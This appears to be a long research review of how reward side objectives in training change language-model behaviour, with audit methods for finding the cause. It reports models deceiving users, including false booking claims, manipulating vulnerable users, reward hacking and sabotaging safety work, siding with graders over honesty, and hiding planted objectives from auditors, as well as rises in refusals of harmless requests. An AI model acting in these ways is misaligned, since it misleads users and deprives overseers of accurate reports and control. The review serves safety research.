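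Deception also can't explain most of the gains. For the Llama sales model, the share of flagged pitches rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra pitches had gone from a 50% chance of winning to a certain win, they would have accounted for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed a great deal of exaggeration, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier wording. A company might therefore be able to filter out the false claims and keep nearly all of the extra sales, although El and Zou didn't try this.

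Like the training that Williams and colleagues used, this method had no separate reward for accuracy. The prompts told the models to be truthful, but the audience could not check any claims, and training reinforced whichever message won. Both studies show the effects of rewarding approval when little or nothing in training rewards accuracy, which is a more extreme case than a product trained on a mixture of rewards.

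### How far simulated users resemble real ones

El and Zou showed human participants pairs of sales texts, one from their trained Llama model and one from the original, and asked which made them more likely to buy. The trained model won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly its share with the simulated customers. This supports using simulated audiences to predict which pitch people will like. It is weaker evidence about deception, because participants never received a product and so couldn't return it or leave a bad review if a claim was false. El and Zou suggest that real users, who know things from outside the conversation, might discourage fabrication.

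The simulated users in the manipulation study are less convincing stand-ins for real people. Language models played the users, and another model had written their gullibility into the script. Williams and colleagues concede that one setting is unrealistic because a harmful choice in it always leads to a good experience. They argue that the results still matter as long as a small minority of real users sometimes reward harmful answers.

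Real chatbots seem likely to have vulnerable users too. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These shares are smaller than the 2% in the experiment, but mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. A real reward model could also detect such users. Meta's model for Love reactions reads up to ten turns of conversation before it scores an answer, so it can learn that different people reward different things.

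The booking result depends least on the psychology of the simulated users. Even customers who aren't gullible may thank an assistant that says it has booked their flight, because they don't find out that the booking failed until after they have given feedback. Any product that asks for a rating immediately after a task has this weakness.

There is not yet evidence of targeting in real products. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases show that vulnerable people used a sycophantic model and that some of its replies to them were plainly dangerous. But the same model also flattered journalists asking about outlines, so the harm could have occurred without the model singling anyone out. To look for targeting, a company could compare how an approval-trained model and its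 control answer users who show signs of distress or dependence. Meta's three models would have suited this comparison, but Han and colleagues broke down their results by topic, not by type of user. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

El and Zou argue that the gap between simulated and real audiences may matter less in future. If people let AI assistants shop for them, a seller's model will be writing for other language models, and a simulated customer will closely match the real one.

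## Narrow rewards that change behaviour across the board

Sometimes a small part of training changes how a model behaves in general. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to reward honesty, caution and similar traits in conversations. The model then scored higher than a control run on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming. Other researchers have found that training on one kind of misbehaviour made a model behave worse in general. None of these studies added a reward for watermarks, style or short answers, so applying their results to those side objectives is an inference.

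### Bad advice in one field, bad behaviour in others

Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, occurs when training a model on bad behaviour in one area leads it to behave badly in many others. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give harmful advice or deceive people.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning a model to give wrong or unsafe medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores on two medical tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30. Its scores also fell on three tests unrelated to medicine, by 0.36 on general misalignment, 0.46 on questions about alignment and 0.27 on compliance with OpenAI's published rules. The damage was therefore about as large outside medicine as within it.

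Reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend, is closer to the problem of side objectives than ordinary fine-tuning is. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the Anthropic team first trained models on text that described reward hacks, then used reinforcement learning in environments where such hacks worked. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. The timing suggests that learning to cheat changed something more general in the models.

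Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour like this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then tested it on tasks that can be passed only by cheating, because the tests contradict the instructions. On one set of these, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. But blatant emergent misalignment stayed near zero, and the model took harmful actions only slightly more often in a separate agentic test. Unlike Anthropic's models, gpt-oss-20b received no extra training on text about reward hacks. The models and environments also differed, so the reason for the different outcomes is unclear.

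A developer can't count on repairing a misaligned model afterwards. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which misaligned behaviour survived later safety training.

### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

A developer that can't close every loophole can tell the model during training that using them is allowed. Earlier experiments used this method, called inoculation prompting, to tie insecure code to prompts that requested it. The model still learns the hack, but is less likely to use it later when no prompt asks for it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this method reduced the wider misbehaviour that followed reward hacking.

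The usual explanation is that permission to cheat changes what the model learns from the reward. Training would otherwise reward the model for doing something the developer doesn't want, but when the model has permission, the same cheat is rewarded as following an instruction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as narrowing the gap between intended and rewarded behaviour.

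They also call the remedy partial, because the behaviour can still generalise in undesirable ways. For example, prompts that merely resembled the training prompt triggered it. Where the permission appears may also matter. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny, who trained models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. This training did not prevent emergent misalignment once the models learned to hack.

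A side objective adds a further difficulty because the developer has to know which behaviour to permit. OpenAI could not have permitted goblins before it knew that its Nerdy reward favoured them.

### Five per cent of training on honesty and similar traits

To build their training data, Jagadeesh and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one of 12 fields, such as health, law or engineering. The situations involved pressure or conflicting interests, so that neither plain helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be a good response. Each conversation had its own criteria for scoring the answer.

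One model was trained on 5% of this material and 95% of OpenAI's standard mixture. The control started from the same model and trained only on the standard mixture, with the same amount of computing. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 and the control 0.41. Across the 53 other tests, the trait-trained model scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher than the control. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

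Some of those tests might resemble the added conversations, so the team trained another model whose added 5% came only from health conversations and gave it 19 tests from other fields. It beat the control on 17 of them. The table gives four results, and higher scores are better in all of them.

| Test | Control | Health-only trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
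| Avoids deception in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be chance. The first is very large, considering that the added training contained only conversations about health.

Another control, the most useful one for anybody designing a reward mixture, used the same conversations but scored the answers for general helpfulness and instruction following. This model was not significantly better than the original control on any of ten representative tests, while the trait reward produced significant gains on seven. The improvement therefore came from the trait reward, not from the conversations alone. A reward's share of training is also a poor guide to its effect, since these two rewards had the same 5% share and the same prompts but very different consequences.

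A drawback of the trait reward was that the model refused more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. On ordinary conversations it rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, or about 12 extra refusals per 1,000 requests. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only prompts that both models had answered. The team didn't report how many of the new refusals were needless.

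A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts from real users, and the trained model improved on 14 of these, by an average of 3.6 points. The gain on the other 37 tests must have averaged about 11.5 points. This larger gain may be partly a response to signs of testing, or real conversations may have left less room to improve because serious failures are rarer in them.

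The published error bars cover variation between test questions, not between training runs. This matters because the trait-trained model also scored 7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, although it was trained on slightly less of the standard data. Either trait training helps with programming, or two runs of this kind can differ by several points for other reasons.

In an outside replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the core results on gpt-oss-20b but got much weaker ones on two other open models. They used their own data and open training environments because OpenAI had not released its own. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to improve the other two models, which were newer and had less room for improvement.

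### Does an alignment reward protect the rest of the mixture?

A developer worried about a side objective might keep rewarding good character alongside it as a safeguard. Khursheed and colleagues tested this safeguard in a harsh case, where another reward directly favoured breaking the model's rules.

gpt-oss-20b was first trained to follow a constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Its five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The last two were included because the original model had neither preference, which made them easy to track. The model trained on documents about the rules, then learned to imitate answers that followed them, and finally went through GRPO, with a judge scoring its answers against the constitution.

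The models were then trained with the opposing reward, which in one experiment favoured answering harmful requests that had a particular form. After 60 training steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in that form, compared with 60% for models with character training. By 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. When the constitution judge continued to score some of the other prompts, the rate at 120 steps was 65%. Character training without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the delay did not come from that rule.

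In the other experiment, the opposing reward came from the programming tasks that allowed cheating. Models with character training also learned to cheat. Questions about the constitution, scored by its judge, made up about a quarter of the text in each training step, but they didn't reduce cheating.

The safeguard was probably so weak because the constitution judge and the opposing reward scored different prompts. On prompts where only cheating was rewarded, no other reward penalised it. A judge that scored the cheating answers themselves would have counteracted that reward, as an accuracy reward does in a mixture that also rewards brevity. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the constitution reward might work better in programming environments like those where the cheating occurred, or in larger quantities.

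Some effects of the character training survived further training. On single-turn writing tasks with a loophole in the grading, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model, even after training that rewarded cheating. After training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on MASK, while the character-trained models barely changed. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even when nothing in the reward discouraged it and the constitution judge was still in use.

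In 92% of cases where a character-trained model gave a harmful answer, its reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. The character-trained models had therefore not simply forgotten their rules. Models trained on three versions of the constitution were about equally harmful by the end, even though each version justified the rules differently. One gave no reasons, another based the rules on the constitution having assigned them, and a third derived them from the interests of the United States.

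These results come from a single 20-billion-parameter model, with one round of character training for each constitution, and every programming environment allowed cheating. A commercial training mixture would rarely conflict so consistently with the rules the model is meant to follow.

The results fit OpenAI's in that the model learned the specific behaviour that training targeted, while other behaviour was less affected. After trait training, fine-tuning on bad medical advice still lowered the two medical scores by 0.31 and 0.21, not much less than before trait training, but it lowered scores on the three unrelated tests by only 0.07 to 0.16. However, OpenAI made this comparison with a model that had not been through any reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

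### Learning to please the grader

Training can change a model's behaviour more broadly even when no reward favours misbehaviour. The model may learn to reason about what its grader, the program or model that scores it, would reward. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking.

Reward seeking differs from reward hacking, as Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A simple game-playing program that scores points by steering a boat in circles is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward. A model that considers faking its test results and decides against it because a grader would notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended. This is hard to detect because an honest model and a reward-seeking one act alike whenever the grader rewards honesty.

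Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs to test whether it follows its grader or another authority. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and guides claiming that OpenAI's grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies indicates whom the model follows. The documents need a second authority with the opposite preference because a model trained only on documents about the grader's preference may infer that users share it.

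The team applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Belief from the documents | Early in training | Late in training |
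|---|---|---|
| Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds that the model would break a promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. Both sets of documents described an authority that demanded honesty, but the late model mostly kept its promises only when that authority was the grader. A test that tempted the model to falsify records gave a similar result.

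The trend also appeared on questions with no moral content. The documents claimed that the authorities disagreed about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the model became more likely to side with the grader during training. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and European law, changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

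The method may exaggerate loyalty to the grader. To check it, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority, and the one trained to please users still appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to that model's training. But a constant exaggeration could not explain why the tendency grew during the o3 run.

The effect varies widely across other models. Training that rewarded hacking raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 on Kimi K2.5, another open model. Olmo 3's developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

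If reward-seeking does take hold, it could be one reason later safety training fails. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the safety grader will reward gets the same score as an honest model, so training cannot favour the honest one. The reward-seeking model may learn only which situations reward honesty.

### A shared character or a general strategy?

OpenAI's researchers favour an explanation based on personas. A model trained on human text can write like many kinds of people, and post-training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. If training rewards something that a worse character would be more likely to write, the model shifts towards that character everywhere.

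Suppose a model gives 99% of its weight to an honest programmer, who writes insecure code 1% of the time, and 1% to a malicious one, who does so 50% of the time. If the model treats one insecure program as evidence about which character it should play, the malicious programmer's share rises to 34%. After a second program, it is 96%. If the prompt had asked for insecure code, both characters would have been equally likely to write it, so the shares wouldn't change. This is how inoculation prompting would work on this account. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation explains why a few narrow examples could change behaviour so much, and why requesting the insecure code could limit the effect.

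Some evidence suggests that models contain personas. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe work that found directions in a model's internal activity linked to toxic characters. Pushing activity along them increased misbehaviour in many tasks. Other work found that training on bad advice suppressed features linked to helpful explanation, and that reactivating those features undid some of the damage. In a blog post on their own study, Jagadeesh and colleagues present its health result as the reverse of an earlier one, in which bad health data led to broad misalignment.

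But a single good-or-bad character can't be the whole explanation. When the OpenAI team compared alignment test scores across many of the company's models, the average correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.107. The strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Khursheed and colleagues' models, which learned to cheat without becoming generally malicious, also fit the persona account poorly.

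Reward-seeking is another way that training can change behaviour broadly, because a habit of working out what the grader will reward is useful in every task. *Physics of RL*, an online post, uses a toy mathematical model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose reward-seeking starts out a thousand times rarer than a habit that works for one kind of task, and each of 300 training updates raises the odds of whatever it rewards by 5%. With one kind of task, every update strengthens both, so reward-seeking stays a thousand times rarer. With two kinds of task, each task's own habit is strengthened by 150 updates, but reward-seeking is strengthened by all 300. The extra 150 multiply its odds by about 1,500, so it ends up more common than either habit.

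*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework meant to replace such arguments with measurements of which training pressures make a trait more common.

The two explanations can both be true, and some of the evidence fits either. OpenAI's trait-trained model may have acquired a better character, or it may have learned that graders now reward honesty. The second explanation, if partly right, would account for the smaller gains on real users' prompts. Højmark and colleagues' method could help settle this. If the trait-trained model stayed honest after learning that its grader preferred finished tasks, its honesty would not depend on the grader.

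### Which side objectives would be most dangerous

All claims here about watermark, style and length rewards are inferred from the covariance rule, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates with a small simulated policy trained by GRPO. In the simulation, a trait could not change if no answer showed it. A side reward can therefore spread dishonesty only if the model is sometimes dishonest already and those answers tend to score well.

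On the persona account, the most dangerous side objective is one that rewards answers a dishonest or manipulative character would be more likely to give. Rewards for user approval fit this best, because they can favour flattery and false reports of success, as with the booking assistant that learned to claim falsely that it had reserved a ticket. Warmth rewards are a less clear case because kind people also sometimes avoid the truth. This may be why the models in the *Nature* study made more mistakes with sad users while still refusing harmful requests. Brevity and a fondness for goblins are both weak signs of character. Length penalties should therefore do mostly local damage, such as the loss of caveats, unless they favour confident guesses over admissions of doubt.

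If reward-seeking is the greater danger, it matters more how far the grader's criteria differ from what users want, and whether the model can infer those criteria. User approval is again a risk, because a model can often predict what will please users. A watermark detector is also a risk, because it rewards something that doesn't benefit the reader. A detector that looks for an obscure statistical pattern may be impossible for a model to reason about, but one that responds to stock phrases or a habit of refusing would be easier to infer. Length limits are also easy to infer, but users often want short answers too, so following the grader does less harm.

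The number of side objectives could matter as well as their content. Each new grader that rewards something different makes training more varied. If the toy model is right, this variety favours reward-seeking, the one strategy that scores well with every grader. A developer could then make reward-seeking more likely by adding several side rewards, even if each would be harmless on its own.

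## Testing a reward change for side effects

A developer that adds a reward knows what it changed, so it can train the model with and without the addition and compare the answers. Many tests instead score answers collected in advance. Lamparth and colleagues proved that such scores cannot reliably distinguish a successful correction of a reward from one that moved the problem to another trait, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

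### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, is a typical fixed test set. It contains pairs of answers, and a reward model gets an item right by scoring the better answer higher. After removing a reward model's bias toward long answers, a developer can use such a set to check that the bias is gone and that the model still ranks answers well. In TriviaQA, by contrast, the model being tested writes the answers itself.

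The proof describes each answer by three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters to users, but the reward is the sum of all three, and the developer corrects it by taking length out. Training with the corrected reward can begin from any of four starting models, which differ only in how the three traits go together in the answers they write. If every trait has a standard deviation of 1, then at the ideal optimum the correction changes the average of another trait by

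−ρ/β

where ρ is that trait's correlation with length in the starting model's answers and β is the price of moving away from the starting model. The table gives an example with β = 1. It reverses one of the paper's correlations, so that shorter answers sound more confident.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
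|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but overconfident |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Problem moved to confidence |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test-set scores are identical in all four rows because the rows use the same test answers and the same two rewards. Adding more prompts or traits to the test set doesn't help, because the outcome depends on which traits occur together in the starting model's own answers, and the test set doesn't measure that.

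Lamparth and colleagues studied removing a preference from a reward, but the same reasoning applies to side objectives, which add one and so reverse the sign of the effect. In this idealised setting, rewarding a trait with weight w shifts every other trait by wρ/β, where ρ is now the correlation with the rewarded trait. Whether a friendliness reward makes a model less truthful therefore depends partly on whether the model's friendlier answers were already less truthful.

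Fixed test sets can still be useful, even though the theorem shows that they can't settle every case. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models of varying quality and scored the results of optimising each one with the others. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with those scores when the reward model was used to pick the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it was used for reinforcement learning. Correlations of this size are high enough for rejecting bad reward models, but not for approving a launch.

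A re-test of a published length correction shows that the correlation between reward and length can mislead when it is calculated across answers to different prompts. The correction subtracts from each answer's reward the amount predicted from its length. Across all answers to a set of everyday requests, it cut the average correlation in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But optimisation compares answers to the same prompt. When Lamparth and colleagues looked at 64 answers to each prompt separately, the average size of the correlation had risen slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three reward models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the answers one reward model picked fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other effects on quality were small, and two reward models picked slightly better answers to the everyday requests, so the re-test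 is stronger evidence against using the correlation across all prompts as a measure than against the correction.

### What the trained models' own answers show

A developer can remove the uncertainty by optimising one model on the original reward and another on the changed reward, then measuring both models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the average quality and the averages of the untargeted traits are enough to distinguish the four outcomes. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by those averages.

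This guarantee covers only the measured traits, so a clean result means, in the paper's words, "no substitution within the measured panel". Averages can also hide a change that affects few people, as when models learned to manipulate the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation. Nobody can observe true quality, so the developer needs a proxy for it. That proxy may miss a loss of quality, as multiple-choice questions did in the length-penalty experiment. A judge that shares the reward's criteria is a particularly poor proxy, as OpenAI's A/B test of user approval showed.

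Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported the evidence needed to certify success. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, though the evidence for two comes from the survey team's own re-tests. Another twelve showed better answers after optimisation but didn't measure enough other traits to show what else had changed. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on answer quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the answers. The corrections may still work, since missing evidence doesn't show that they failed.

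Only one of the works, by Srivastava and colleagues, measured how often the optimised model refused harmless requests. It found these refusals 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common than with the uncorrected reward. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted the training data of a reward model, which then did 44 points worse on one set of safety comparisons. They traced the drop to giving less weight to examples in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. They did not train a chatbot with this reward model, but one trained with it might well have refused more harmless requests.

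### Which models to train

The survey team's checklist asks developers to do four things:

- Optimise against the changed reward and report both quality and untargeted traits, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report how widely the reward's scores vary before and after the change, because rescaling alters training without altering any ranking.
- Repeat the test on at least two starting models from different families.
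- Try the correction at partial strength if quality doesn't improve.

Their own length-penalty experiment had only one starting model and no measure of refusals, which shows how demanding even this short list is.

The most important addition when testing a side objective is a control run without the side reward. This comparison can still mislead if the new reward also reduces the influence of the old ones, as the watermark detector did. In that case, a second control should keep the old rewards at their reduced weights and leave out the new one. GRPO cancels any uniform change in reward scale, so a developer using it could instead replace the side reward with a random score that has the same spread.

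Testing a reward at several weights, such as half the planned weight, the planned weight and double, helps to separate real side effects from chance, because a real side effect should usually grow with the weight. In Meta's test, the loss of helpfulness grew with the weight on "Love" reactions but the rise in safety violations did not, so the evidence is stronger that the loss of helpfulness was a real effect. The lower weights also show whether weakening a correction would be enough. If quality improves at partial strength, the full correction was too strong, but if quality falls at every strength, the correction has probably removed something useful and weakening it won't help.

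Even a company with a single product has reason to test a second starting model, because its next release will have a different starting model and a clean result on the current one may not hold. Testing a second model gives some idea of how much the result could change. The company should also repeat the audit with every release.

Developers also need to test changes in combination, since each part of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Testing every combination of two changes takes four training runs (neither change, each alone, and both), and five changes would take 32. Developers can use fewer runs by training one model with all the changes, one without each change in turn, and one with none, which takes seven runs for five changes. This shows whether dropping any single change would remove a side effect. But if two changes can each cause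 the side effect alone, dropping only one of them makes no difference, so both look harmless.

### What to measure

A basic panel covers five traits. Each needs a companion measure, because a model can improve on one of them for the wrong reason.

| Trait | Measure | Companion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Errors in free-form answers, including answers to users who are upset or mistaken | How often the model declines to answer, and how much it leaves out |
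| Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | Whether right answers still get higher confidence than wrong ones |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers abandoned when a user objects | Wrong answers corrected when a user objects |
| Harmful compliance | Share of harmful requests answered | Over-refusal |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests declined | Harmful compliance |

If the side reward applies only to certain prompts, as the "Nerdy" reward did, the panel should cover both those prompts and others.

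An automated search of the reward model can suggest further traits to check. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched the reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used in their length-penalty experiment. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured ten that a strong judge model disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A trained model won't necessarily learn these traits, so the developer still has to check its answers for them.

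### How many prompts and how many runs

Suppose the control model refuses 5% of harmless requests, and the developer wants to notice if the side reward raises this to 8%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of prompts for each model is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the chance of detection. With these numbers,

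n = 7.84 · (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

With 250 prompts, a test would detect the same rise only about 28% of the time. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take more than 8,000 prompts per model.

The formula applies when the two models answer different prompts. Giving both models the same prompts takes fewer prompts, because the developer can count the ones on which the models differ. If the new model alone refuses 4% of the prompts and the control alone refuses 1%, about 430 prompts are enough to detect the three-point rise in refusals.

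None of these figures allows for variation between training runs. Suppose the refusal rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point when the developer repeats the same recipe with different random seeds. With one run of each kind and 1,055 prompts per model, the chance of detecting the rise drops from 80% to about 39%. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 56%. A test that ignores this variation would also falsely report a difference between two runs of the same recipe about 27% of the time.

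Only more runs can reduce the error that comes from training. Four runs of each kind would halve it, from 1.4 points to 0.7. Four may still be too few for less stable measures, since the trivia scores under the heavier length penalty varied very widely across four seeds.

Testing five traits also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Lamparth and colleagues choose not to correct for this because they would rather flag a harmless change than miss a harmful one. That choice suits an early warning, as long as the developer repeats the test before acting on the result.

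### Cheaper substitutes for full runs

Testing three reward weights and a control, with four seeds each on two starting models, takes 32 runs. Lamparth and colleagues could do twelve because they trained small add-on weights for a 3-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. At frontier scale, 32 full runs would be very expensive, even though they could all share the same pretrained models. But a large company can do a single control run at full scale, since Meta and OpenAI have both trained several versions of a large model for tests with users. A reasonable compromise is to vary reward weights and seeds on small models, then train one candidate and one control at full scale.

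Best-of-n selection, which Verma and colleagues used to repair watermarked answers, leaves the model itself unchanged, as Lambert notes. It can therefore reveal a reward change's side effects without any training. The developer scores the same n answers with the old and new rewards, then compares each reward's top-scoring answer on the panel. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the answers selected with one reward model became more sycophantic as n grew, while those selected with another became less so.

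However, best-of-n can't move far from the starting model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the KL divergence between the two as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 3.2 for 64 answers and 5.0 for 405, and reaching 10 would take about 60,000 answers to every prompt. Selection also can't make any behaviour more than n times as common. If one answer in 10,000 mentions goblins, the best of 64 can raise that to at most 0.64%, whereas training can keep increasing it.

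Best-of-n selection also treats each prompt separately, so it can't show whether a reward on some prompts changes the answers to others. It would probably have missed the goblins outside the Nerdy personality and the trivia errors that followed a length penalty on open-ended requests. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. A bad best-of-n result is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a long training run will avoid side effects.

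A developer can estimate the effect of stronger optimisation by weighting each of the starting model's answers by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, and taking the weighted average of each trait. With enough answers, this gives the result at the ideal optimum. The estimate is unreliable when training would favour answers that the starting model rarely writes. In the length-penalty experiment, β was so small that one answer per prompt would usually have received nearly all the weight.

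Short training runs capture effects that spread between prompts, but they can miss problems that appear late, such as a slowly growing verbal habit or o3's increasing tendency to side with its grader. Developers should test several checkpoints from a short run. If a trait is still changing at the last checkpoint, only a longer run will show where it ends up.

### When to stop a launch

Lamparth and colleagues count a trait as changed when the difference exceeds its margin of error, for example 1.96 standard errors. This rule works for classifying experiments but not for approving products, because a developer could pass by running a small test with a wide margin of error, and even a trivial change would fail a test with enough prompts.

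A better test sets the largest acceptable harm in advance and passes the model only if the evidence rules out anything worse. Suppose the limit is a rise of two percentage points in over-refusal, and the rate goes from 5% to 5.5%. With 1,055 prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval extends to a rise of about 2.4 points, so the model doesn't pass yet. With 4,000 prompts per model and the same rates, the interval ends at about 1.5 points and the model passes. A real test should widen the interval to allow for variation between training runs.

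Statistics can't determine the limit on a side effect, because it depends on how many people will use the model and how badly a failure could hurt them. The limit should be much stricter for help with weapons than for needless refusals of cooking questions. Whoever sets it should do so before seeing the results, and a gain in user approval shouldn't offset a failure on honesty or safety. The hardest model to reject will be one that is better overall but worse on one trait. OpenAI faced a similar case when users preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o.

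A developer whose model fails will probably adjust the reward and try again, which gradually turns the panel into another training target. Under this rule, a model exactly at the limit passes by luck 2.5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten such models passes is 22%. The final decision should therefore be based on prompts that nobody used while adjusting the reward.

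## Tracing an unexplained behaviour to its source in training

An auditor who finds that a finished model flatters users or refuses ordinary requests starts with only the behaviour, which any of dozens of rewards and datasets could have caused. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a practice case in which the cause was known. They planted an objective in a model and asked four teams, who knew nothing about it, to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed.

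### A blind audit of a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, an extreme form of the reward-seeking later measured in o3. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to avoid admitting its objective. The model also exploited the other five, which it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

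Each team had three days. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to expose the model's side objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. An auditor can look up which texts activate a feature and then check whether that feature is also active when the model writes an ordinary answer.

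Searching the data was easier here than it would be in most real cases, because the training text described the objective in words. A reward in a commercial training mixture need not be described in any document and may appear only in the scores attached to millions of answers. An auditor without those scores could read every document in the training set and still miss it.

The result also can't show how much access to the weights and data helped, since only one team lacked it. Some methods need neither, including a technique from the study in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Training had taught the model not to reveal what it knew when writing as the assistant, but it could still reveal it when writing as the user.

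### Audits by AI investigators

Anthropic later had an AI agent investigate the same model. Bricken and colleagues report in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) that the agent found the root cause in 13% of its investigations. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings from many parallel investigations.

A single planted objective is a narrow test, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users or inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from disclosing the behaviour.

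Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator, questioning each model and then making ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the average success rates, with 16 investigations per model for each set of tools.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
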